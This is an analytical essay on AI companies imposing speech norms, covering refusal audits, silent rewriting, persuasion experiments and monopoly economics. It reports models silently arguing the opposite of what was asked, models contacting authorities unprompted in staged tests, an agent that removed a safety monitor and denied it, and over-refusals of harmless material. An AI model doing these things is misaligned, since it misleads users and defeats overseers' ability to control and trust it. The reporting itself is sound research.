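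Nobody knows why this happens. The training data might contain less criticism of these governments, or the companies might have trained their models to be careful about protests in dangerous places. The Board could not tell a deliberate rule from an accidental one, and it warns against trusting the explanations that models generate. Some models' responses cited a general policy against criticising named world leaders such as China's Xi Jinping, but the same models then wrote the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump. A false explanation like this hides the unequal treatment more than no explanation would, because a user who believes that the rule applies to everyone has less reason to complain or try another model.

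A persistent user could probably have got the flyer from another model, because if ten models refuse 34% of requests on average, at least one refuses no more than 34%. The result therefore doesn't show that customers had no alternative. The Board tested only in English. It also switched off the cloud companies' extra filters and told every model to follow the user's instructions exactly, so people using ordinary apps may meet more refusals.

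### Worse help and slanted defaults

The model could agree to edit the divorce book but do it badly. The Board found a mild form of this when some models, asked for a satirical limerick, wrote one that contained no criticism, which it counted as a refusal. An edit that misses a third of the errors is harder to spot than a limerick with no criticism. None of these audits measured the quality of the help, so they can't show how common the problem is.

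A company with a technical lead can do more of this without losing customers. Suppose OpenAnthropic's model can find 95% of the errors in a manuscript and the next best model finds 80%. OpenAnthropic could let its model find only 81% of the errors in Blorple manuscripts, and its customers would still do worse by leaving. If the next best model found 94%, they would leave almost as soon as the quality slipped.

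A default is what the model does when the user hasn't specified anything. If a publisher asks for catalogue entries, the model might call a book about divorce "provocative" and a book about modern families "thoughtful". The publisher can change either word, but has to notice it and replace it. Experiments on persuasion can test whether such wording changes what readers believe, but the publisher has the extra work either way.

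Researchers often look for slant with questionnaires. Brookings, for instance, used a Pew Research Center quiz and the Political Compass Test, in which respondents rate how strongly they agree with 62 statements. Questionnaires make models easy to compare, but the publisher never asks its model for an opinion on taxes, and a model that scores in the exact centre could still write a worse blurb for one side.

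The Oversight Board also asked the models for yes-or-no opinions. The models declined about equally often for both groups of countries. When they answered, they were more likely to recommend supporting a permissive government and more likely to advise against protesting a restrictive one, often because of the danger to the protester. So a model's answers can favor democracy and still discourage people from protesting in the places where protest is least free.

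### Silent rewriting

The model can also write something different from what the user requested without saying so. Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University tested for this in a chapter of the report by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues. They sampled 50 headlines from 30 news sources popular in the United States and had AI models turn them into 264 questions, such as whether the government should preserve $1.1 billion in funding for public broadcasting. They then asked four models to argue both "yes" and "no" to each question, once as a direct answer and once as a social media post, which produced 1,056 texts per model.

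The models refused nothing, and the direct answers took the requested side more than 90% of the time. The posts were less reliable:

| Model | Asked for "yes", argued "no" | Asked for "no", argued "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 3% |
| Grok 4 | 2% | 6% |

GPT-4o switched sides most often on free speech, in four of the five posts that should have argued "no". One question was whether suspending a professor for online comments about Gaza would infringe academic freedom. Asked to argue that it would not, GPT-4o instead wrote that silencing educators undermines academic freedom, a view many people would agree with.

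These figures are approximate. GPT-4o itself judged which side each text took, and its judgements were 89% accurate when Greene and Shapiro checked them against human coders. The 2–6% for Gemini and Grok could therefore be noise. The gap between 6% and 22% on the same questions is harder to explain as noise. But some questions were loaded. One asked whether event organisers should always prioritise safety, and a model that failed to argue "no" may have misunderstood the task. Greene and Shapiro didn't test other wordings or repeat their prompts.

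A user who reads the post will see that it argues the wrong side. But if the model turns "a sin" into "a painful mistake" in the Spanish translation and nobody at the publisher reads Spanish, the publisher will print a view that the author didn't express. A company that generates thousands of messages a day and reads only a few of them could also miss such changes.

### Monitoring, bans and inherited rules

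A company whose model edits all of a publisher's drafts and answers all its letters could see what the publisher considered and cut, while a printer sees only the finished book. The company could keep that record, flag it for staff or pass it to the authorities. In Theo Browne's staged tests, models sometimes contacted the authorities themselves. Monitoring can enforce a norm even if the model never refuses a request, because people who expect to be reported may not ask, and an audit of the model's answers can't count requests that nobody made.

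The company can also close the publisher's account. According to the Oversight Board, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, xAI and OpenAI all instruct users not to break local laws. Many countries' laws restrict speech, so if the divorce book criticises another religion, it may be legal in the publisher's country but a crime where some of its readers live. The company then has to decide which country's law to apply. Banning the account would stop work on the other eleven books too.

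Social media has better procedures for contesting such decisions than AI models do. The Oversight Board can make binding rulings about individual posts on Meta's platforms. Its report on AI models only recommends steps, such as telling users whether a law, a company policy or government pressure affected an answer.

Finally, the company's rules can affect people who have never dealt with it, because a bank's customer service tool, a coding assistant and a creative writing app can all run on the same model. The Board points out that the businesses behind these products can add their own rules but may find it hard to remove those in the model. The developer's terms can also require each business to apply the developer's usage policy to its customers. If the publisher builds a study guide on the model to answer readers' questions about its books, it may have to bar those readers from asking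 questions that it would be happy to answer.

This also makes the rule look easier to escape than it is. If the publisher switches to another editing app that runs on the same model, the rule still applies.

### How the divorce book disappears

Suppose a publisher plans twelve books, each of which would bring in $7,000 and cost $10,000 to produce without AI or $4,000 with it. Eleven are produced with AI and make a profit of $3,000 each. If the model won't help with the twelfth, a book about divorce, that book would lose $3,000, so the publisher drops it. Nobody has banned the book, and the publisher may describe the decision as purely commercial. Authors who hear about it will offer the publisher fewer books of that kind.

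If a rival model can do the work for $5,000, the book makes a $2,000 profit and gets published. Any rival that keeps the cost below $7,000 is enough, even if it isn't a very good model.

A publisher that does without the model can lose money even if its book still costs $10,000 to produce, as it did before AI existed. Once AI makes most other books cheaper to produce, competition lowers the price of all books. If the book would once have brought in $12,000 but now brings in only $7,000, a $2,000 profit becomes a $3,000 loss. The loss grows as more publishers use the model, because prices fall further.

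### What published rules can do

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. The rules now follow from five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

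For the publisher, the most useful part of OpenAI's Model Spec is its warning against models that privately decide what a person "really" wants. Such a model substitutes its own judgement and risks "paternalism or worse", according to the passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but the user decides whether to send it. A model that softened the divorce book without saying so would therefore break OpenAI's rules.

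Under the new Spec, models should also follow "relevant social and professional norms", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). It matters whose norms count as relevant, because the publisher's readers may think it ordinary to call divorce a sin, while people elsewhere find it cruel. But *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the rules are still defaults. The rule about norms is one of them, so the publisher can tell the model to write for its own readers.

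Outsiders can see changes to OpenAI's Model Spec much more easily than they can contest them. OpenAI publishes each version, so anyone can compare them line by line. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, did so and found that OpenAI had removed sections telling its models to love humanity and be curious. OpenAI had described such cuts as retiring style guidance, but he thought loving humanity was not a matter of style. OpenAI has invited members of the public to say where they disagree with the new Spec, so he can object, but the company decides.

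OpenAI's published rule is also a statement of intent, and the company concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it. Constantin notes that a week earlier OpenAI had reported that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. The publisher can use a published rule to show that a rewritten translation is a fault and ask for a correction, but it still has to find the fault first.

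### Alignment as a censor's toolkit

*Alignment* is the work of making an AI model behave as people intend. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that alignment researchers are unintentionally building tools for censors. The methods work regardless of whose intentions they serve. A developer can use the same training to stop a model from explaining how to build a bomb or from discussing a massacre. Research that makes the first kind of refusal harder to get around also strengthens the second.

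Ball and Hackemann also compare how deeply the methods change a model. Filtering the training data changes it most, because a model can't describe an event it has never encountered unless someone supplies the information later. The effects of further training last, though a determined user can sometimes undo them. Hidden instructions and output filters leave the model's knowledge intact. A company would probably use these to keep up with changing manners, since they are quick and cheap, but it would have to start with the training data if it wanted people to forget something.

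Most of their evidence comes from China. The regulator there reportedly tells developers to test their models with 20,000 to 70,000 questions, and to prepare another 5,000 to 10,000 that the models must refuse. About half of those concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Financial Times journalists watched a Chinese model called Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal.

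The main example of a private owner is Elon Musk, who announced that he would "fix" answers from Grok that he disagreed with. The model's tone soon changed, but an instruction to be more "politically incorrect" also led it to praise Hitler, which Musk presumably hadn't intended. A state can use these methods systematically, as the Chinese cases show. The Grok case shows that a private owner can also change a model's politics quickly, but may not be able to control the result.

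Some censorship also spreads unintentionally. Western models tend to censor their answers when people write to them in Simplified Chinese, because censors had already filtered the Chinese text the models were trained on. This might explain part of what the Oversight Board found, though the Board wrote its requests in English.

Ball and Hackemann consider the objection that they exaggerate, since governments have blunter tools, such as banning foreign models, and courts in liberal democracies can protect free speech. They answer that courts may not stop a private owner, because the US Constitution's First Amendment might protect a company that manipulates its own model. They don't want alignment research to stop. They recommend better audits, public education and competition among models, because they doubt that any single model can be neutral. Competition isn't available as a remedy in cases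 2 and 3.

Peter is more hopeful, because other people can use the same methods to undo a company's choices. Online communities have removed the refusals from open-weight models, and the American company Perplexity retrained a DeepSeek model to remove its censorship shortly after its release. Newer techniques adjust only a small part of a model, so fairly small groups can afford to do this. Peter suggests that a coalition of doctors could align a model to give sound information about vaccines, and a federation of religious publishers could produce one that edits books about sin.

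This is a good answer as long as people can get the parameters of a capable model. Outsiders can retrain a closed model only if the company allows it, and in case 2 the best model would probably be closed. In case 3, running a strong enough alternative would be illegal. Peter adds that companies may learn to make their models harder to realign, that the original training data still shapes the result, and that serving a large audience is expensive. People with bad intentions can also realign a model.

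A further difficulty is that the best open-weight models in late 2026 are Chinese, and the 2025 audit by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues ranked the models from Alibaba and DeepSeek lowest for their free-speech culture. Someone who leaves an American company to escape its rules may find other rules in the new model. The publisher might not mind, because it publishes nothing about Taiwan, but a newspaper would have to retrain the model or keep using two models.

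### Power that a company doesn't use

The points above concern companies that do impose rules, but the philosopher Philip Pettit has argued, most fully in *Republicanism* (1997), that power over others can wrong them even if nobody uses it. In his account, one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Power is arbitrary when nothing forces the holder to take account of the interests and opinions of the people affected.

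Pettit's standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master never gives an unwelcome order, but he could give one at any time, so the slave has to watch his moods and keep him happy. Pettit thinks the slave is unfree despite being left alone. By the same reasoning, OpenAnthropic would dominate its customers in case 2 even if its model had no slant, because it could add one at any time with a few lines of hidden text. The publisher might drop the divorce book in case OpenAnthropic did so.

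Other philosophers, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is. A master who will almost certainly never interfere takes away very little freedom, and so does a company with strong commercial reasons to leave its customers alone. On this view, one can't say how much harm a company's monopoly does without knowing its motives. Those motives matter less on Pettit's view, since they can change and the customers have no control over them.

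Another reply is that users consent. Nobody forced the publisher to accept the company's terms, and the company is free to decide what it will help people write. This is convincing in case 1, where the publisher turned down other offers, but much weaker when there is only one offer and refusing it means losing money on every book. If the terms also let the company change its rules later, the publisher has consented to rules that don't exist yet.

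Pettit would not accept consent as a full answer even in case 1, because people can freely agree to put themselves at someone else's mercy. But the publisher in case 1 can leave if the rules get worse, so it isn't really at the company's mercy. Pettit's argument is most useful for cases 2 and 3, where it explains why customers need a way to make a monopolist answer to them even if its record is good.

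### Refusals that most people accept

Hardly anyone objects when a model refuses to help make a nerve agent. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, who want far fewer refusals, agree that chatbots must not produce bomb-making manuals or plans for school shootings. These refusals meet the definition of enforcement, and people accept them for reasons that don't apply to the divorce book.

A ban on instructions for weapons protects people who haven't agreed to the risk and can't avoid it by switching models. Legislatures have already outlawed most of the conduct involved, so the company isn't inventing a norm. The ban can also be narrow, and most users lose nothing by it. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama take their standard from human rights law, which requires a restriction on speech to be clear, to serve a legitimate aim such as protecting other people's rights, and to go no further than that aim requires.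 That standard can allow a ban on instructions for nerve agents, but probably not one on text that might upset divorced readers.

It is good that the publisher of the divorce book can switch to another model, but refusing to give a user the recipe for a nerve agent fails if a rival's model will provide it. People therefore want every company to have the same rule against providing it.

Ball and Hackemann mention a libertarian objection that nobody expects Microsoft to check whether someone is using Word to write a radical pamphlet or instructions for making a weapon. The comparison works for the pamphlet, since an AI model mostly saves its author time, but it works less well for the weapon, because Word, unlike the model, can't supply knowledge that the writer lacks.

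Companies use the word "harm" for very different things. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) listed among its goals both preventing serious harm to users and others and protecting OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm". A rule that protects a company's reputation may forbid things that have no victim.

According to a 2024 essay in Time, ChatGPT and Gemini both described Lenny Bruce, an American comedian of the 1950s and 60s, as groundbreaking, but would not give examples of the material that made him so. Gemini explained that his words could be "hurtful or even harmful to certain audiences". A court had convicted Bruce of obscenity for his act, and he received a posthumous pardon in 2003.

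## Whether AI models change what users believe and how they write

A company can also spread a norm without refusing or penalising anything. Suppose the author of the divorce book writes with a model that helps with whatever she asks. Each time she starts to type "a sin", it suggests "a painful mistake", which she can accept with one key or ignore. Two years later, she types "a painful mistake" without prompting.

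*Influence*, as opposed to norm enforcement, means that a model's output changes what people believe, or what they think of as the normal way to say something, while saying the opposite carries no new penalty. The author could have written "a sin" at any point without penalty. Influence isn't wrong in itself, since good teachers and good books have it too, but a monopolist would choose its direction for nearly everyone. Changing supplier is also a weaker defence against influence than against a refusal, because the customer keeps her changed opinions.

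### Writing with slanted suggestions

Research on this kind of influence largely starts with *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), in which Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that offered to continue their sentences. It had hidden instructions to argue either that social media was good or that it was bad.

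People who used the favourable assistant were twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media was good, and the critical assistant had about the same effect in the other direction. Laziness explains only part of this, since people on average wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and those who took four to six minutes over the post still shifted towards the assistant's view. In a survey later in the session, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone.

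Opinions shifted by about 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of a group to about the 58th percentile. Few people noticed the slant. Even among those who disagreed with their assistant, only 30% thought its suggestions were unbalanced.

It isn't clear why writing with the assistant changed people's opinions. Their posts leaned towards its view from the first sentence, but if its arguments had persuaded them, the posts should have moved that way gradually. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people partly infer their opinions from their own behaviour, so someone who has just defended social media in writing may conclude that they like it.

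The researchers deliberately made the slant strong. With only one hidden instruction, GPT-3 tended to agree with writers who had clearly taken the other side, so the researchers had to repeat the instruction throughout the post. An assistant without such reminders might mostly reinforce what its user already thinks.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues extended the work in March 2026 with two experiments on 2,582 people, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues*. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, and people probably have firmer views about these than about social media. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's position. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that the shift was roughly half a point on a five-point scale, even for people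 who didn't accept the suggested text, and that warnings about bias made no meaningful difference.

### Asking a model for advice

People also ask models what to do. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues had 299 American Democrats and Republicans play a mayor who divides money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. Each person drafted a budget, discussed it with a version of GPT-3.5 and then revised it. The researchers had made some versions liberal, some conservative and some neutral, and didn't tell participants which one they were using.

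Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education by 5.7 percentage points on average and gave veterans 5.5 points more. Republicans who talked to the liberal version raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6. The versions used much the same persuasive techniques, but the conservative one stressed themes such as safety and the sacrifices of veterans, while the liberal one stressed themes such as equity. A company could therefore slant advice without making the model say anything false.

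In a second task, people used the model to learn about unfamiliar topics. On topics that liberals usually favour, such as multifamily housing, even the neutral version moved members of both parties in the liberal direction, and the liberal version had no further effect. So a model may still shift opinion when its company adds no slant on purpose. Some movement is also normal in any conversation. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), a study of 83 people, 59% of those who talked to a chatbot that always disagreed with them changed their opinion, as did 31% of those who talked to a balanced one.

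### Models that openly try to persuade

In the largest trials, researchers instruct a model to change people's minds and pay people to talk to it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Conversations averaged nine minutes and moved opinions by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points.

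Chatbots changed voters' views of presidential candidates less than their views of a ballot measure. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes a study in which Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans chat with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the model's candidate rose by two or three points on a 100-point scale. The effect was over ten points in Massachusetts, where the chats were about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the presidential result was "not a huge effect" but was substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign advertisements.

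The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a model was 27% more persuasive when told to use facts and evidence than when just told to persuade. But this instruction also made its claims less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with that instruction, compared with 78% under other instructions.

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), pitted models against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The models won by 4.6 points. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Listeners could barely tell which claims were false.

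It is less clear whether conversation itself makes a model more persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive or personally tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The 2025 trial by Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. That trial was very large, so its result on conversation probably deserves more weight. The two studies had fairly similar results on tailoring, which added less than one point in the larger trial. A company's detailed knowledge of its users may therefore be less useful for persuading them than many people fear.

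Others besides a monopolist would have persuasive models too. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, and had a second model pick the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about six points to nine, roughly level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. If people can run such models themselves, supporters of Blorple can use them to answer supporters of Greeble. That is harder if the most persuasive model belongs to OpenAnthropic and won't argue for Blorple. The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues raises the possibility that suppliers could tip a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even when both sides have equal access.

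### What happens in ordinary use

People in these trials agreed to discuss politics with an AI model. In the study by Lin and colleagues, they knew it would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia. A monopolist's customers would mostly be using its model for other tasks, such as planning trips and writing emails.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something much closer to this. They built a general-purpose assistant, and 3,160 registered voters spent four weeks getting to know it. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's position on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other users had an ordinary assistant, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation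 about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

One reason for the small effect is that the subject seldom came up. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added an economics story to the news page and suggested economic topics to everyone. The other reason is that a passing mention has little influence. Adjusting for the people who never saw one only raises the estimate to about 0.07, and users whose habits gave the assistant more chances to bring up basic income didn't change their views more than the rest.

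This is the best evidence against the idea that a company could quietly steer the public's political opinions, but it has limits. Eight weeks is short, the hidden instruction was restrained, and a company could instead train a slant into the model. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few people have firm views on it, so they expect even smaller effects on more divisive issues.

Hidden persuasion can also drive customers away. In the experiment, people with the slanted assistant were somewhat more likely to call it biased and less willing to keep using it. OpenAnthropic would have to worry about this in case 1, but in cases 2 and 3 it could slant its assistant more than the experiment did.

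### Fading, distrust and better information

Most of these effects shrink after the conversation ends. Researchers have followed people up at different intervals, and these figures are for attitudes:

| Trial | Time since the conversation | Share of the first effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues, on social media | 3 weeks | about 60% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 1 month | 36–42% |
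| Lin and colleagues, as described by Vargiu and Nai | 1 month | about a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 5–10 months | 14% |

The first row comes from an extra test in which the researchers paid people to discuss social media with an assistant, which for some of them was slanted in favour of social media. Smaller effects can last too. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that conversations with a persuasive chatbot changed people's moral judgements for at least two weeks. But a single conversation is a poor guide to the effect of daily use, because the next conversation can renew the effect before it fades.

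The evidence conflicts on whether being suspicious protects people from AI persuasion. Velez and colleagues cite two studies from 2026, one finding that models were less persuasive when people thought they were politically biased, and another finding that a brief lesson about AI helped people resist. But Fisher and colleagues found that people who recognised a model's slant were swayed about as much as people who didn't, though their sample may have been too small to detect a difference. Warnings also didn't help much in experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues. Perhaps people are on guard when a chatbot argues with them about politics, but not when AI completes their sentences.

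Models can also make people's beliefs more accurate. Across nine trials that Velez and colleagues cite, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, a far larger effect than that of the hidden campaign for or against basic income. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a study of 400 participants, found that a reflective conversation with AI made people more willing to accept that they might be wrong, and that the effect had not faded after 14 days. A monopolist with an accurate model might leave the public better informed than it is now, but the public would depend on the company to keep the model accurate.

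### Style and manners

A model can influence how people write even if it never discusses politics. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Everyone wrote four short pieces in English: one each about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and an email asking their boss for leave. About half received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

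GPT-4o often suggested pizza as the food and Christmas as the festival, though the researchers hadn't asked for Western suggestions. With its help, Indian participants wrote more like Americans, and some described their own food and festivals as an outsider might. The suggestions cut their writing time by 35%, which gave them a good reason to accept them. On average, the model wrote 53% of the text in their essays, compared with 42% in the Americans' essays.

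GPT-4o adapted once the writer had mentioned something Indian, so participants could still write about Diwali. But Indian participants had to correct suggestions in more of their essays and saved less time with each suggestion they accepted. This is close to enforcement, because it was slightly easier to follow the American default.

The experiment was small and covered one session. Some of the similarity arises simply because texts from the same model resemble each other. Agarwal and colleagues didn't test whether people kept writing that way after the suggestions stopped, as the divorce book's author does.

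Still, style may be easier to influence than political opinion. Velez and colleagues' hidden campaign had few chances to influence users because people seldom discuss basic income. Every email has a tone, a greeting and some degree of directness, so a model that helps write emails can influence these each time. If small effects build up at all, they should do so in manners before political opinions.

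### A small shift across a billion users

Suppose a monopolist with a billion users wants them to answer "yes" to some question, and that its hidden slant works as well as the one on basic income. An average shift of 1 percentage point would be

1,000,000,000 × 0.01 = 10 million people.

That number is very uncertain. The 95% range for the 1-point estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so anywhere from 16 million people moving the wrong way to 37 million moving the right way. Each participant in the experiment also received arguments against what they already believed, whereas the monopolist wants everybody to say "yes" and can only gain people who don't already say it. If half of them already do, 5 million is a better guess.

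Years of use could make the total larger. If each eight-week period adds a shift *m*, and a share *r* of the accumulated shift survives to the next period, the total approaches

m + mr + mr² + … = m / (1 − r).

If *m* is 5 million people, the total levels off at about 8 million when *r* is 0.4 and at 50 million when *r* is 0.9. The share left after a month in the large trials was about 0.4, which supports the lower figure, and the weekly surveys by Velez and colleagues showed no clear sign that the effect grew over time. But constant reminders might make *r* much higher than it is after a single conversation, and *m* might fall once the company has persuaded the people who were easiest to persuade.

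This total effect depends heavily on whether the company has rivals. If four companies had 250 million users each, and two pushed "yes" while two pushed "no" equally hard, the shifts would roughly cancel out. If three pushed "yes" and one pushed "no", half of the effect would remain. With a monopolist, the full effect would remain unless newspapers, churches or friends pushed back. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the same concern, that many people using one biased model could shift a whole population's position.

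The sum also treats people as if they never talked to each other. Someone who changes her mind may persuade her friends, or they may talk her out of it. The experiments can't show which is more common, because they measure each participant separately.

Nobody has tested the effects of using a single system for years, either. The research on repeated use covers much simpler tasks. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged 300 groups of faces as more happy or more sad, and changed their answer about a third of the time when an AI disagreed. This shows that people often defer to a machine on close calls, but it is little evidence of what they would come to believe about divorce after ten years of using one.

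A monopoly would make the long-term effect harder to measure, because these experiments need a control group. If nearly everyone used the same model, even the few who avoided it would regularly read what others had written with its help. Researchers could compare people's opinions and writing with those from before the monopoly, but they would struggle to separate the model's effect from other changes.

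## Why a monopolist would impose norms when it costs money

A monopolist that refuses to edit the divorce book loses a sale. If it cared only about money, it would edit both that book and one praising divorce, and charge for each. This is a serious objection to premise 4, that the company would have reason to police what its customers say. In one well-known economic model, a monopolist even caters to more tastes than competing firms would.

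### A monopolist that serves every taste

In 1952 the economist Peter Steiner asked which programmes radio stations would choose to broadcast. In his model, a station earns money from advertisers in proportion to its audience. Each listener likes one kind of programme and switches off if nobody broadcasts it, and stations that broadcast the same kind split its audience equally. Suppose a town has three channels and 1,000 listeners, of whom 660 want pop music, 200 want talk and 140 want classical music:

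| Who owns the channels | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Listeners served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three rivals | Pop (220) | Pop (220) | Pop (220) | 660 |
| One monopolist | Pop (660) | Talk (200) | Classical (140) | 1,000 |

None of the rivals wants to change, because a station that switched from pop to talk would swap 220 listeners for 200. A monopolist gains nothing by playing pop on a second channel, since that channel would only take listeners from its first. It uses the other two channels for talk and classical music, so everybody gets something they like.

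Cunningham and Alexander (2002), in *A Theory of Broadcast Media Concentration and Commercial Advertising*, call the conditions for this result restrictive. One condition is that channels are scarce. With six rivals in the same town, four would play pop to 165 listeners each, and the other two would do better with talk and classical music than by joining them. Another is that listeners refuse second choices. If fans of talk and classical music would put up with pop when nothing else was on, the monopolist could reach all 1,000 listeners with one channel and save the cost of the other two. Customers who need an AI model for their work will also put up with a second choice, so the publisher will keep using the model for the other eleven books even if it won't help with the twelfth.

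Later economists have found the comparison less clear-cut than Steiner did. Anderson and Coate (1999), in *Market Provision of Broadcasting*, criticised older models for fixing the number of advertisements in each programme. They let stations choose the number, and still found that a monopoly could sometimes leave society better off. In 1996, the US Congress relaxed the limits on local radio ownership. *Mergers, Station Entry, and Programming Variety in Radio Broadcasting* compared 243 markets in 1993 and 1997 and found that concentration reduced the entry of new stations but increased the variety of programmes. This suggests that owners spread their stations across different formats to leave no gap for a newcomer. A monopolist that didn't fear newcomers would have less reason to do this.

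Unlike a broadcast channel, which carries one programme at a time, an AI model can help one customer write a sermon against divorce and the next write a reply, so rivals wouldn't have to choose between Greeble and Blorple customers. This removes the monopolist's advantage in Steiner's model, but it strengthens the wider objection, because serving one more taste costs almost nothing. Stratechery's *Aggregator's AI Risk* similarly argues that Google's and Facebook's business depends on serving everyone, and that if users had caught Facebook meddling in politics, many would have left and its market value would have plunged.

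A monopolist might still impose a norm because its owner wants something besides money, because outsiders may punish it for being permissive, or because one strict rule may be cheaper to run than many local ones.

### Owners who pay for a norm

Economists have studied owners who give up profit for something they like better. In *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), Gary Becker described employers with a "taste for discrimination". The encyclopaedia article *Discrimination, Economic* defines the strength of such a taste as the amount of money a person will give up to satisfy it. *Investigating the link between competition and discrimination* (Black 1999) gives the example of an employer who prefers men and pays more to hire men who are no more skilled than the women he turns away. In a perfectly competitive market, rivals without the prejudice have lower costs and eventually drive him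 out of business, but he can carry on indefinitely if he faces little competition.

The same reasoning applies to an owner who dislikes Blorple. Let *b* be the strength of the norm the company imposes, with *b* = 0 for no norm. Let π(*b*) be the company's yearly profit, *s* the owner's share of it, and v(*b*) the amount of money that the owner's satisfaction with the norm is worth to them. The owner's total benefit is

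U = s·π(b) + v(b).

Suppose a monopolist makes $100 billion a year, and a norm against Blorple projects would cost it $3 billion a year. An owner with 15% of the company would receive $14.55 billion instead of $15 billion, a loss of $450 million, and the other shareholders would lose the remaining $2.55 billion. The owner will impose the norm if they would pay more than $450 million a year to have it.

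Suppose the same owner instead holds 15% of a company with similar sales but many rivals, which have pushed its profit down to $2 billion. The owner's share of a $3 billion cost is still $450 million, but the company now loses $1 billion a year. Lenders and other shareholders have no reason to keep covering that loss, so the owner has to pay for it personally or drop the norm. The norm would also cost more than $3 billion, because Blorple customers who could only complain to a monopolist would switch to a rival.

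An owner can also choose how strong to make the norm. They will strengthen it until a little more satisfaction is worth exactly what it costs them:

v′(b) = −s·π′(b).

For example, let the norm cost the company 3*b*² billion dollars a year, and let the owner value it at 0.6*b* billion. The best choice for the owner is then *b* = 0.1/*s*:

| Owner's share of profit | Strength of norm (b) | Yearly cost to the company | Yearly cost to the owner |
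|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10 | $30 million | $30 million |
| 15% | 0.67 | $1.3 billion | $200 million |
| 5% | 2.00 | $12 billion | $600 million |

The owner has the same tastes in each row. As the owner's share of the profit falls, the other shareholders pay more of the cost, so the owner imposes a stronger norm. This can only happen if the owner keeps control of the company with a small share of its profit. Some companies make that possible by issuing two classes of stock, one with many more votes per share. Mark Zuckerberg, for instance, held about 13% of Meta's shares in 2025 but about 60% of the votes.

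### Whether the stock market would stop them

Alchian and Kessel (1962), in *Competition, Monopoly, and the Pursuit of Money*, point out that a monopolist may face competition for its ownership even if it faces none for its customers. If investors pay 20 times yearly profit for a company, the monopolist above is worth $1.94 trillion with the norm and $2 trillion without it. A buyer who didn't care about Blorple could buy the company, drop the norm and gain $60 billion. MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on Becker make the same point about prejudice, that the least prejudiced firms should be able to buy out the rest.

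But few buyers could raise $2 trillion, and an owner with most of the votes can refuse to sell. The lecture notes also cover a 1982 version of Becker's model by the economist Matthew Goldberg, in which owners enjoy hiring people they favour and accept lower profits to do so. Such an owner would want a higher price for the company than its profits alone would justify.

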